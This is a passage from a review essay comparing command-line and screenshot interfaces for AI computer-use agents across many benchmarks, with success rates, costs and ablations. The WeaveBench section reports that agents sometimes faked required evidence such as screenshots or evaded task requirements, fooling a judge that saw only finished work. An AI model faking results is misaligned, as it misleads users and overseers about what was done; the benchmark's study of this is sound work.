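The suite was designed to show where commands help, so it can't show which interface is better in general. A language model proposed 56 tasks, and three people kept the 45 that sounded like something a real user would ask. Every task needed a working solution by command but didn't have to be practical by screen. About 20 of the 45 involve apps, such as the expense tracker Pro Expense, that keep their records in private databases, so the terminal agents' lead depends partly on root access.

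Some of the tasks involve information that is less hidden than the paper suggests. The paper describes app permissions as facts that no app displays, but Android's Settings app lists them.

The suite matters more to users who make such requests often, but neither it nor the older benchmarks measure how often these requests come up. If a tenth of someone's requests resembled the suite and the rest resembled AndroidWorld, Claude Code would lead GUI-Owl by about six points. If half resembled the suite, the lead would be about 19 points.

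The suite provides some evidence that the interface itself matters. MiniMax M2.7, the weakest model among the terminal agents, trailed GUI-Owl by more than ten points on AndroidWorld and by 26 on MobileWorld, but it completed 66.7% of the tasks on the suite, twice GUI-Owl's 33.3%. A difference in general model strength can't explain this reversal. GUI-Owl may be unusually bad at sums and comparisons, but commands also make these calculations much easier, since a database can add up a month's expenses in one request.

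### Was the interface the only difference?

The agents differed in their models as well as their interfaces. Three of the four terminal agents in the main comparison used models from Anthropic or OpenAI, while the screenshot agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Extra training on phone tasks partly offset this difference for GUI-Owl and MAI-UI. The terminal agents had no such training, but they received long instructions about how Android stores data.

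The failed runs suggest that the choice of models mattered. In 27% of the failed screenshot runs that Gu and colleagues classified, the agent repeated the same action 30 to 50 times until it ran out of steps. Using screenshots does not force an agent to do this, and a stronger model would probably try something else.

The most common mistake by terminal agents, in 21% of their classified failures, was saving data where the app didn't read it. This mistake comes more directly from the interface. One agent added text messages to Android's standard database when the messaging app had its own. Some agents then checked their work by reading back the same database, which confirmed that the data was there but not that the app could use it.

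Gu and colleagues also attribute the screenshot agents' poor results on tasks involving several apps to the interface, since the agent sees only one screen at a time. Later results make this doubtful. About 62% of MobileWorld's tasks involve more than one app, and *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists much higher scores on the benchmark for models using only the screen, with GPT-5.6 Sol completing 70.1%, Kimi K3 74.4% and Qwen-UI-Agent-27B 82.1%. Qwen-UI-Agent-27B has fewer parameters than GUI-Owl, so a small model isn't necessarily a weak screenshot agent. All three scores are well above Claude Code's 51.9% from the terminal, but the models are newer than Opus 4.7, so the results don't show that the screen is the better interface either.

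The study's appendix has the closest thing to a fair comparison. On MobileWorld's public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 56.4% as a screenshot agent, 4.5 points above its score from the terminal. The two scores come from different harnesses, and a single run of 117 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the terminal improved Opus's success rate on this benchmark, even with access to the servers.

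A proper test would run the same model from the terminal alone and from the screen alone, on the same tasks and with the same step limit. Repeating it with a strong and a weak model would show whether the better interface depends on the model. The terminal agent should also be tested with and without root access, because an ordinary phone allows much less than the virtual phones did.

Later phone studies have run only part of this test. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with and without commands. It completed 69.8% of AndroidWorld tasks by screen alone and 74.4% when it could also run commands. Across three benchmarks, the gain was only 2.3 points, about as large as the variation between runs. About one command in six failed, often because of faulty syntax, a wrong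 file path or a missing permission. Neither this study nor *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which also combined the two interfaces, tested an agent limited to commands. Jiang and colleagues gave phone agents commands, but those commands replay recorded taps and so still depend on the app's screens.

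## Experiments that change the command interface

Terminal agents on desktops and phones often failed because no command did what the task required. Researchers can measure the effect of missing commands by giving the same model a different set of commands and rerunning the same tasks.

### Repairing the commands

Zhou and colleagues changed the command interface in *GUI vs. CLI* after GPT-5.5 had completed 48.2% of 440 desktop tasks using prepared commands. They had GPT-5.5 compare the verifiers' code with the code behind the commands and judge, for each check a verifier could make, whether any command could reliably produce the required result. The commands could do so for only 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 then repaired or added commands until tests showed that they could satisfy every check, and people inspected each stage.

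With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 completed 69.3% of the tasks, which was 93 more tasks than before and ten percentage points above the best screenshot agent. GPT-5.5's mean time per task fell from 188 to 163 seconds.

The 69.3% is an upper bound on what better commands could have done for this agent, because the repairs were based on the verifiers' requirements, whereas a developer who writes commands in advance has to guess what users will ask for. The screenshot agents had no equivalent help. Zhou and colleagues gave them detailed directions on some tasks, which had almost no effect, but nobody redesigned an application's menus to suit the verifiers. The bound also applies only to GPT-5.5 working with supplied commands, so a stronger model or an agent free to write code might do better.

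Missing or faulty commands explained less of the failure than the error analysis had suggested. Zhou and colleagues had identified them as the main cause of 75 of 80 failed runs. If those runs had no other problems, the repairs should have removed more than 90% of failures, but they reduced the number of failed tasks by only about 40%, from 228 to 135. An agent that has the right command can still overlook it or combine it wrongly with others.

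The gains also varied by kind of work. Success rose from 22.4% to 81.6% on notes and references and from 50% to 95% on communication. It stayed at 35.3% on web browsing and fell by three tasks on documents and two on spreadsheets. Those small drops could be due to chance, but complete commands clearly weren't enough for these kinds of work.

### Many narrow tools or a few general ones

A longer list of commands doesn't necessarily cover more tasks. Bechard and colleagues gave tool-use agents publicly available MCP servers for the three business platforms. They also tested an agent whose only tool could send any request to a platform's API. The table gives the range of success rates across four models, except in the last column, which covers only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

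| Platform | Tools on the list | Tool-use agent | Terminal agent | Agent with one API tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5–18.5% | 73.6–79.1% | 72.6–79.5% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2–48.9% | 71.3–80.2% | 80.3–80.8% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6–68.9% | 67.6–76.8% | 68.1–77.8% |

The seven ERPNext tools worked best because they were general. The same tool could create an invoice, a customer or any other kind of record. ServiceNow's tools each did one specific job, and none could order from the catalogue, read a dashboard chart or open a given page. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 had no matching tool.

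Bechard and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 444 tasks that all the agents could in principle do. The tool-use agents completed 52% to 60% of these tasks, and the terminal agents completed 73% to 79%. Part of the remaining gap came from tools that left out options. For example, a tool for creating incidents might accept only a few fields when the API accepts dozens.

The agent with the single API tool succeeded about as often as the terminal agent. With Sonnet, it completed 73.5% of all 729 tasks, compared with 72.7% for the terminal agent and 32.9% for the agent with the tool lists. It also cost less, at $0.15 per task against the terminal agent's $0.56. With Opus, the API and terminal agents again had almost the same success rates, and they cost $0.25 and $1.22 per task.

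An agent with one API tool has no shell or files, so on these tasks the terminal agent's advantage over tool-use agents came from unrestricted access to the API. Bechard and colleagues reply that their tasks were too short for the shell to help much. A terminal agent can save a large table to a file and search it there, or update 50 records with one loop. The API agent has to read the whole table into its history and take 50 steps to update the records. The argument is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it.

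### Skills that agents write for themselves

Agents can also improve an interface by recording how to use it. Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent running Sonnet keep a folder of notes and scripts while it worked through each platform's tasks in order.

| Platform | Change in success rate | Cost per task without notes | Cost per task with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | +3.4 points | $0.78 | $0.44 |
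| ERPNext | +5.3 points | $0.46 | $0.35 |
| GitLab | +1.6 points | $0.28 | $0.31 |

The gains in success are small and could be due to chance, since the agent went through each platform only once. The 43.7% saving on ServiceNow is more convincing. The agent recorded procedures mainly during the first third of the tasks, then reused them instead of exploring the API again. On GitLab, it could already use most of the API, so it had little to record beyond details such as `plainhtml`, the undocumented name of a project template.

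On ServiceNow, the terminal agent with notes still cost more than the agent with a single API tool and no notes, which cost $0.17 per task. For short tasks like these, simplifying the interface saved more money than giving the agent notes.

Notes can also do harm if agents write them too early. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three terminal agents to write skills before attempting each task. The agents' success rates fell by 8 to 12 points, whereas skills from human experts raised them by 18 to 25 points. The agents sometimes didn't find their own skills later, diverted effort from the task to writing, or followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. Bechard and colleagues' agent wrote its notes after trying things out and confirmed each procedure on at least one later task, which probably explains much of the difference. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) also found that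 agent-written skills helped, but less than human-written ones.

### How CLI-Anything wraps a program

CLI-Anything uses a coding agent to produce commands like those Zhou and colleagues repaired. According to *Deep Dive into CLI-Anything* (2026), a user points Claude Code at the source code of a program such as the image editor GIMP, and Claude Code follows a written seven-phase procedure.

Yang and colleagues, who created the project, describe the main steps. The coding agent first finds out which functions the menus call, how the program stores its documents and whether it can run without a window. It then designs commands around the things a user works with, such as layers, pages or cameras. As with Blender, the commands edit a saved project and the real program produces the final result, because a simplified copy might handle fonts or filters differently. Most of the interfaces also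 include an undo history. Finally, the coding agent tests the commands and writes a short guide for other agents.

The tests have to inspect the output, because a program can finish without an error and still produce nothing. The GIMP commands, for example, report a failure if the exported image doesn't exist.

This method works best when a program already has a scripting interface, as Blender does. The card game Slay the Spire II has none, so Yang and colleagues wrote a modification that runs inside the game. The modification reads the cards, enemies and available choices, and offers 24 actions, such as playing a card. Some actions press the game's on-screen buttons from within the program. An outside developer can therefore add a text interface to a program that lacks one, but only if the software allows such changes.

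By June 2026 the catalogue had 83 entries, 65 of them made with CLI-Anything's method or contributed to it. Yang and colleagues offer this breadth as evidence that the method generalises, but they didn't measure how often agents complete tasks with the commands. A program can also be in the catalogue even if most of its functions have no command, and Zhou and colleagues' figure of 37.6% suggests that this is common.

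### A Decade in a Day

Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, studied text interfaces in two experiments. In the first, they used old releases of the same software to get different interfaces. They gave agents 255 tasks in six desktop applications, with four releases of each application. The model, harness, tasks and verifiers stayed the same. The agents wrote code using each program's software development kit (SDK), the set of functions it offers to programmers, instead of operating the screen.

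Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. The largest gain was in QGIS, a program for making maps, where Haiku's success rate rose from 33% to 65%. One task was to colour countries by GDP in bands of equal width. With the old release, the agent had to construct eleven bands itself, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. The new release has an operation that creates all the bands from a single width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

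Wu and colleagues kept only tasks whose result could be achieved in every release, so missing features don't explain the gains. They attribute the gains to operations that are easier to find and closer to what users want. But interface design may not account for the whole improvement, because newer releases may also have fewer faults, and the models may have been trained on more code written for those releases.

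One weakness that remained in every release was that programs often let an agent change something without an equally direct way to read it back. QGIS, for instance, has a function that sets the angle of a map symbol but no matching function that returns it.

The second experiment tested ANIS, a system that generates commands from an installed program. ANIS collects the operations the program has registered, the properties of its objects and the entries in its menus. A language model writes a command for each of these, and ANIS runs it in the program. ANIS keeps the command only if the command's change is still there after it saves and reopens the file. If the program allows it, ANIS adds a second command that reads the changed property. It then groups the commands, which can number in the thousands, by the objects they act on.

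ANIS can also combine a sequence of commands into one when the sequence recurs in at least three requests with a shared purpose. It then tests the new command on a clean file. For example, it combined five QGIS steps for laying out a printed map with a legend, scale bar and title into a single command.

Wu and colleagues compared these commands with the SDK and with commands they generated using CLI-Anything, on 368 tasks in eight applications.

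| Interface | Success, DeepSeek | Success, Haiku | Tokens per task, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with packaged sequences | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

A task counts as a success if any of three attempts passes, so these rates are higher than a user would see from one attempt. An agent with an independent 50% chance on each attempt would score 87.5% by this measure.

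The clearest benefit of ANIS is the 73% reduction in tokens. Its single commands raised success over the SDK by only 13 or 14 tasks per model, which could be due to chance. The packaged sequences added a little more, but ANIS had derived them from runs on the same tasks. When Wu and colleagues held out 110 tasks for testing, the sequences raised the number completed from 64 to 67.

CLI-Anything did badly because it lacked too many of the commands it needed. Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7% of its failures to this, and ANIS had more than 20 times as many commands. This is strong evidence that an incomplete set of commands can severely limit an agent that has no other interface.

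The SDK result matters more for ordinary terminal agents, which can write their own code. With the SDK and no prepared commands, DeepSeek completed almost as many tasks overall as with ANIS, and far more in FreeCAD (96.8% against 77.4%). Changing the model helped about as much as changing the interface. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.4% of all tasks using only the SDK, slightly more than DeepSeek did with the best version of ANIS. If a program has a good scripting interface, a capable terminal agent may need new commands mainly to save tokens.

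Access to the official manuals did little to make up for the lack of a better interface. Across four models, it changed success with the SDK by between −1.9 and +1.4 points.

Commands that read the state of a file proved much more useful. When Wu and colleagues told DeepSeek not to use them, its success rate with ANIS fell from 72.3% to 60.3%, and its success rate on spreadsheets fell by half. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Without reading the chair's starting position, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees, received a message that the command had succeeded, and left the chair facing the wrong way. A screenshot agent gets some of this feedback automatically, but designers have to build it into a text interface.

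*ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) found a larger benefit from redesigning a text interface, but not for every program. Replacing LibreOffice's native programming interface with structured descriptions of each document and a set of higher-level actions raised success on 60 tasks by 28 to 38 points. On 20 tasks in draw.io, which already had an MCP server for agents, the new interface did no better than the existing server with GPT-5.4 and worse with Sonnet 4.6. The value of a new interface therefore depends on how usable the existing one is.

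Xie and Chen also report that GPT-5.4 completed 81.6% of 380 tasks through their interface but only 6.6% as a screenshot agent. Only the text agents received hints about what the verifier would check. On a sample of 30 tasks, the hints raised GPT-5.4's successes from 26 to 29, so they explain only a small part of the gap. But GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* as a screenshot agent, which suggests that Xie and Chen's tasks, or the way the model operated the screen in their experiment, put it at an unusual disadvantage.

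### Can missing interfaces be generated?

Zhou and colleagues left open whether anyone could build commands with good coverage without consulting the verifiers. *A Decade in a Day* gives a partly positive answer. Wu and colleagues finished developing ANIS before applying it to the spreadsheet program Calc and to GIMP, and they didn't adjust the resulting commands. With DeepSeek, the single commands still did slightly better than the SDK in both programs.

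Claude Code took between 17 and 36 hours per application to generate the commands. That is quick compared with most software projects, and many users could share the result. But Wu and colleagues don't report what the work cost, so it is unclear how many tasks it would take for the token savings to cover it. In a much faster step reported by Xie and Chen, GPT-5.4 turned a description of an API into one view and two actions in 25 seconds. But people had already reviewed that description, so what the program could do was known before the step began, and they still had to review the search for a usable interface and any special connecting code.

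All eight applications in the ANIS experiment are open-source programs with scripting interfaces. Closed software is harder to work with because it may store data in an unreadable form and offer no functions to outside programs. Xie and Chen exclude such software, arguing that for most common functions, another application will be suitable. This may be true of photo editing, but an employee can't replace the company's payroll system just because an agent can use another one more easily.

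Song and colleagues could add 13 API endpoints to a forum because they ran the server themselves. A customer of a commercial online service can't do this, however good the coding agent is. The customer could write commands that press the website's buttons, but those commands would still depend on the screen.

ANIS has trouble with some programs because their operations depend on what the user has already selected or built. It tests commands automatically, so it can reject a valid one when it fails to recreate the right conditions. This happened in FreeCAD and Blender, and a necessary command was missing in 28.6% of ANIS's failures in FreeCAD.

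The effect on visual work is harder to judge. When Xie and Chen gave the agent a screenshot at every step of 44 GIMP tasks, its average score barely changed, from 44.1 to 43.7. They suspect the agent lacked actions to work on what it saw, such as selecting a particular object in a picture. If so, images won't help a terminal agent much until it also has commands that can act on their content.

Someone also has to maintain the commands. A new release can change a function or file format, and agents can't use a new feature through the command interface until it has a command. ANIS could run again after each major release, which would take another day or so per application. CLI-Anything relies on contributors, whose work Yang and colleagues review before adding it to the catalogue. Review doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Zhou and colleagues found commands that behaved differently from their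 documentation.

Bechard and colleagues recommend that software vendors make anything a user can do on the screen possible through the API as well. Vendors know their products best and can update both interfaces together, but they will do this extra work only if they consider it worthwhile.

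## Agents given both interfaces

An agent with both interfaces could match the better one on every task if it always chose correctly, but it often chooses badly. Zhang and colleagues predicted that the two kinds of agent would converge, and in many hybrid systems they have. Most of these systems also add planners, checkers or extra agents, so their higher scores may come from those additions rather than from the second interface.

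### Adding tools to a screen

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) reported an early direct test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 201 tasks in ten open-source applications, including VS Code, Blender and the flashcard program Anki. It tried each task three times with the screen, three with a fixed list of MCP tools and three with both, with a limit of five minutes per attempt. The verifiers detected events inside the applications, so they could grade all three versions the same way.

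| Steps a person needed on screen | Tasks | Screen | Tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All | 201 | 70.6% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

Overall, the hybrid agent completed nine more tasks than the screen agent, seven of them in the hardest group. This gain is small for a set of this size, where a single success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. Some of the gain may also reflect the time limit, which caused 19% of the screen agent's failures and 2% of the hybrid agent's.

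The labels are slightly misleading because the "GUI-only" agent could also run shell commands, so the experiment measured what predefined tools add to an agent that already has a screen and a shell. The tools were incomplete, and missing functions caused about half of the failures when the agent had only those tools. The success rates are of historical interest only, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date.

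### A programmer and a screen operator

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several models. An orchestrator, OpenAI's o3, uses a screenshot to choose the next subtask and assigns it to one of two specialists. The programmer, o4-mini, writes and corrects Python or Bash scripts for up to 20 rounds. The operator, an OpenAI model trained for computer use, clicks and types for up to 25 steps. Another model then summarises the specialist's work for the orchestrator, which also receives a new screenshot. The specialist starts its next subtask with an empty history so that old scripts and screenshots don't accumulate.

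CoAct-1 completed 60.8% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, the best published result at the time. The researchers also tested it with only one of its specialist agents.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Programmer only | Operator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 104 | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Web browser, mail, video player | 78 | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Image and code editors | 48 | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
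| Operating system | 24 | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Several applications | 101 | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| Overall | | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

Adding code raised the score by 10 points overall and by 21 points on office work. The programmer and the operator did about equally well on office tasks when working alone, so the large gain from combining them suggests they succeeded on different tasks or different parts of the same task.

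The orchestrator contributed more than the second interface did. The operator's model completed 31.4% of the tasks by itself with a limit of 100 steps. Under the orchestrator, still using only the screen, it completed 50.7%. About two thirds of the total improvement therefore came from the harness, including the stronger model that did the planning. When Song and colleagues replaced o3 with o4-mini as the orchestrator, the full system fell to 43.4%, below the 50.7% that the screen-only operator reached under o3.

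### An agent that prefers the browser

Bechard and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement on their three business platforms. They gave one model both a terminal and a browser, and told it to prefer the terminal for working with data. The table gives success rates and costs per task.

| Model and tasks | Terminal | Browser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, ServiceNow | 73.6%, $0.78 | 72.4%, $4.49 | 72.1%, $3.02 |
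| Sonnet 4.6, all platforms | 72.7%, $0.56 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.0%, $1.94 |
| Opus 4.6, ServiceNow | 79.1%, $1.94 | 77.6%, $4.21 | 83.0%, $2.57 |
| Opus 4.6, all platforms | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 81.4%, $2.22 |

On ServiceNow, the hybrid agent with Sonnet cost about four times as much as the terminal agent and was no more successful. With Opus, the hybrid agent had the highest success rate of any agent, but its lead over the terminal agent was 13 tasks out of 330, which could be due to chance. Much of the lead may also come from the ten impersonation tasks, which no terminal agent completed.

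Sonnet's problem was choosing the interface. On ServiceNow, it made 82% of its tool calls in the browser, despite the instructions. That figure somewhat overstates its preference for the browser, because a task takes more calls there than in the terminal. At Sonnet's averages of 20.2 calls per task in the browser and 10.8 in the terminal, 82% of calls would correspond to about 70% of tasks.

The agent used the terminal almost only to create records and used the browser for nearly everything else. Some of these choices were good, such as impersonating users through the website's menu and, on chart tasks, looking up the dashboard's address from the terminal before opening it in the browser. But it filtered lists by clicking through menus, which took 30 to 50 calls and often used up its turn limit. The terminal agent could produce the same filtered list in a few calls by writing the conditions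 into a web address.

### Is the ceiling really 89%?

Bechard and colleagues compare Sonnet's separate terminal and browser runs to estimate how many tasks could be completed with better choices between the two interfaces. On ServiceNow, both agents completed 188 of the 330 tasks, the terminal agent alone completed another 55, and the browser agent alone completed another 51. Always choosing the agent that succeeded would therefore complete 294 tasks, or 89.1%.

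This figure overstates the benefit of the second interface because part of the gain comes from chance. Two runs of the same terminal agent would also succeed on slightly different tasks, so picking the better run for each task would raise the score even without a browser. The published data allow a rough estimate of this increase.

Let $p_i$ be the terminal agent's chance of completing task $i$. The expected number of tasks that it completes on one run but not on another is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all tasks. If the tasks are independent, this sum is also the variance of $S$, the number of tasks completed in a run:

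$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \mathrm{Var}(S)$$

Bechard and colleagues ran agents three times on ServiceNow and found standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, or 1.65 to 4.6 of the 330 tasks. Squaring these task counts gives about 3 to 21 tasks that one run would complete and another would not. The terminal and browser agents differed on 55 and 51 tasks, so chance can explain some of the difference, but probably less than half.

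A realistic chooser might know which interface is better for each task, but it can't predict which runs will succeed by luck. Luck could explain some of the browser's 51 extra successes, but no more than a second terminal run would have added, which is at most about 21. That leaves at least 30, so the chooser would complete at least 273 tasks, or about 83%. The true ceiling is therefore probably between 83% and 89%. This estimate is rough because the repeated runs used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Sonnet, and three runs are too few to measure variation well.

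Other evidence also suggests that most of the difference is real. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about 67 tasks would have been completed only by the terminal agent and 63 only by the browser agent. The actual numbers were 55 and 51. Tasks that one agent failed were harder than average for the other too, but the browser agent still completed 51 of the 87 that the terminal agent failed. Impersonation alone probably accounts for nine or ten of those 51.

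Even a very crude rule would have improved on Sonnet's choices. An agent that used the browser for impersonation tasks and the terminal for everything else would have completed roughly 76% of the tasks, for little more than the cost of using the terminal alone. Bechard and colleagues recommend using the terminal by default and the browser for a few known types of task, but they didn't test a rule of this kind.

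### Tasks that need both

A second interface may add little to a task that an agent can complete with either one alone. For *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 114 tasks that they judged to require both. In one, the agent has to notice a burst of errors on a web dashboard, edit the server's configuration file and check the dashboard again. In another, it plays a desktop game to find a fault in the graphics or physics, then corrects the source code. In the best runs, agents made a median of 76 tool calls and switched between the interfaces 16 times.

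On OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 1.8% of the tasks with only the screen, 3.5% with only the command line and 35.1% with both. The gap is largely due to task selection, because the researchers looked for tasks that need both interfaces. The results show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. The screen-only agents were also limited by their screenshots, which filled the context window before they could finish.

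The harness had a large effect here too. With the same added tools for using the screen, Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 13.2% in Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex CLI, where it passed 35.1%, than in Claude Code, where it passed 14.9%. An unsuitable harness could therefore cut a model's pass rate by more than half, even with the same interfaces.

Many tasks required evidence such as a screenshot, and agents that got stuck sometimes faked it. An AI judge passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the tasks when it saw only the finished work, but on only 33.3% when it could also inspect the agent's actions. In failed runs by three leading models, faking results or otherwise evading the requirements was the most common problem, at about 35%, while misreading the screen accounted for less than 4%. In some of these evasions, the agent used the command line where the task called for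 the graphical interface. An ordinary user might accept such a shortcut if the result were correct.

GPT-5.5 tended to use the shell even when it needed the screen. It took screenshots with shell commands more than twice as often as with the provided tool, and it also moved the mouse with scripts. Sonnet's preference for the browser on ServiceNow therefore does not hold for all language models.

### Code first, with a specialist for the screen

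*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the choice between interfaces. Its main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, works through a shell, Python and a file editor, and has no mouse. If it finds no way to do part of a task with code, it delegates that part to a screen specialist with a separate history. Another specialist handles websites, mainly through the page's code. When the main agent reports that it has finished, a checker given only the user's request inspects the saved files and data, and can send the agent back to work up to three times.

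The researchers tested StateAct on the 108 long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0 against the same model using screenshots in a standard harness. They also removed parts of StateAct to see what each contributed.

| Version | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots in a standard harness | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Full StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Main agent uses the screen itself, without the specialist | 18.5% | 51.3% |
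| No final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| No written plan or summaries of old steps | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Shell only, without specialists or final check | 15.7% | 45.9% |

The full system completed only about seven more tasks than the screenshot agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in cost, about $7.80 per task against $72, is much too large to be explained by chance.

StateAct used the screen specialist on 28 tasks. That figure excludes the website specialist, which also clicks on pages but finds the buttons through the page's code instead of screenshots. The screen specialist accounted for 1.1% of the main agent's steps, but the researchers count each delegation as one step, even though a specialist can take up to 50 turns. When those turns are counted, its share rises to about 11%.

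The version of StateAct whose main agent could use both code and the screen itself scored slightly below the screenshot agent. StateAct's benefit therefore depended on how it divided the work, not just on adding code to the screen. The specialist may help by discouraging unnecessary clicking or by keeping screenshots out of the main agent's history, but this test doesn't separate the two effects.

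Yang and colleagues use the shell-only result to argue that code alone is insufficient, but the shell-only version also lacked the specialists and the final check, which weakens this evidence. A fair test would remove only the screen. The final check was of limited help, because it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined. It could detect a missing or unsaved file, but it usually repeated the main agent's misunderstanding of what the file should contain.

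On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct and the screenshot agent had similar success rates, 78.4% and 77.3%. The difference was larger on phones, where StateAct raised the partial score from 69.0% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld and from 51.3% to 70.1% on MobileWorld.

*PhoneHarness* describes a similar division of labour for phones, with an outer model that can run commands, call tools or delegate work to a screen agent. Li and colleagues tested it on 124 tasks, using Seed2.0-Pro as both the outer model and the screen agent. The combined system completed 75.0% of the tasks, compared with 62.1% for the same model working directly on the phone.

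The published rates imply a gain of 16 tasks, and where it came from is fairly clear:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Model alone | With PhoneHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone settings and device functions | 30 | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Using one app by screen | 30 | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Work assisted by tools | 35 | 28.6% | 74.3% |
| Carrying information between apps | 29 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

The gain on tool-assisted tasks equals the entire net improvement. These tasks involve services such as email, web search and document creation, which PhoneHarness supplies as ready-made tools, and some verifiers also check that the agent called a particular tool. The result is good evidence that tools help on tasks designed around them, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from commands rather than from the tools or the harness. With the harness, the agent completed four fewer single-app tasks.

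In PhoneHarness, as in CoAct-1, the choice of controlling model affected results more than the choice of screen agent. With Seed2.0-Pro operating the screen, PhoneHarness passed 74.8% of tasks when DeepSeek V4 Flash was the controlling model and 57.3% when HY3-preview was. With DeepSeek as the controlling model, replacing the screen agent changed the pass rate by only about six percentage points.

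### Code, accessibility and the screen together

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) added a third interface, the desktop's accessibility tree, to code and screenshots with a mouse. Through the tree, a model using the paper's system, HCU, can send several actions at once, tell the program to wait until a window opens, and receive a short list of what changed.

When an agent combines interfaces, a command sent through the accessibility tree may open a window over the place where the agent was about to click, a problem that agents with only one interface rarely face. Before every click, HCU therefore compares the current window layout with the last screenshot. If the layout has changed, it blocks the click and sends a new screenshot. It makes a similar check before operating an element from the tree.

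The researchers removed one part at a time while running GPT-5.4 on OSWorld:

| Version | Score | Steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, accessibility and screen | 65.6% | 28.6 | $2.52 |
| Without the screen | 66.1% | 32.2 | $2.45 |
| Without accessibility | 62.8% | 33.3 | $2.82 |
| CUA Driver, an existing system with all three | 62.3% | 40.7 | $5.65 |

Removing the screen left the score essentially unchanged, though the agent took a few more steps. An agent that works only through text can therefore do very well on these tasks if the text includes the controls on the screen. *WeaveBench* also reports that an agent limited to the command line matched a screenshot agent using the same model on OSWorld, in about half the steps. But Wang and colleagues never tested their agent without code, so their experiment doesn't show how much code contributed.

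HCU and CUA Driver offer the same three interfaces, so HCU's advantage must come from the design of the tools and the instructions that explain them. Without those instructions, 17% of the agent's accessibility and screen calls were malformed, up from 1%.

The results on OSWorld 2.0 are less clear. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.2% of the tasks with HCU and 31.4% as a screenshot agent, but with only 108 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. It cost about 20% less per task with HCU. GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 72.4% with HCU. OpenAI reported 72.6% for it as a screenshot agent, but on only some of the tasks. There is no sign that the extra interfaces raised this model's score.

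Models also used the same options very differently. On the desktop through HCU, GPT-5.4 made 80% of its calls through the accessibility tree, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% through screenshots and the mouse. Both scored about three points higher with HCU than with CUA Driver. A rule that corrects one model's habits, such as telling it to try the terminal first, may therefore be unnecessary or harmful for another.

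## Whether the gap closes as models improve

The choice between two interfaces matters less if models come to succeed equally often with both. Models may already be close to that point on business websites, judging by how far browser agents caught up between the 2024 study of WebArena and Bechard and colleagues' 2026 study.

But the two studies used somewhat different tasks and scoring, so comparing them is a poor way to measure a trend. A better method is to give successive versions of one model the same tasks through both interfaces.

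### Writing software through a code editor

*Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compares terminal and screenshot agents using three versions of Claude Sonnet released between October 2024 and May 2025. The screenshot agent had to do software engineering tasks by clicking and typing in the code editor VS Code. This is a hard test for a screenshot agent, because programs are text and shells suit programmers.

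The test had 15 sets of 20 tasks, which included repairing reported bugs, querying databases, writing code to reproduce a picture of a web page, and changing the editor's settings. Most sets were scored by the number of successes, but a few gave partial credit, so the averages below mix the two measures. A hybrid agent had the same editor plus a shell and file-editing commands.

| Model | Screen only | Screen, shell and file editing | Gap |
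|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 50.7% | 28.4 points |

The hybrid agent's advantage came almost entirely from text. A terminal agent using Sonnet 4, which received any necessary pictures with its instructions, scored 48.8%.

Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that continued progress may eventually close the gap. Their results for individual task sets make this trend look much less general:

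| Task set | Gap, Sonnet 3.5 | Gap, Sonnet 3.7 | Gap, Sonnet 4 |
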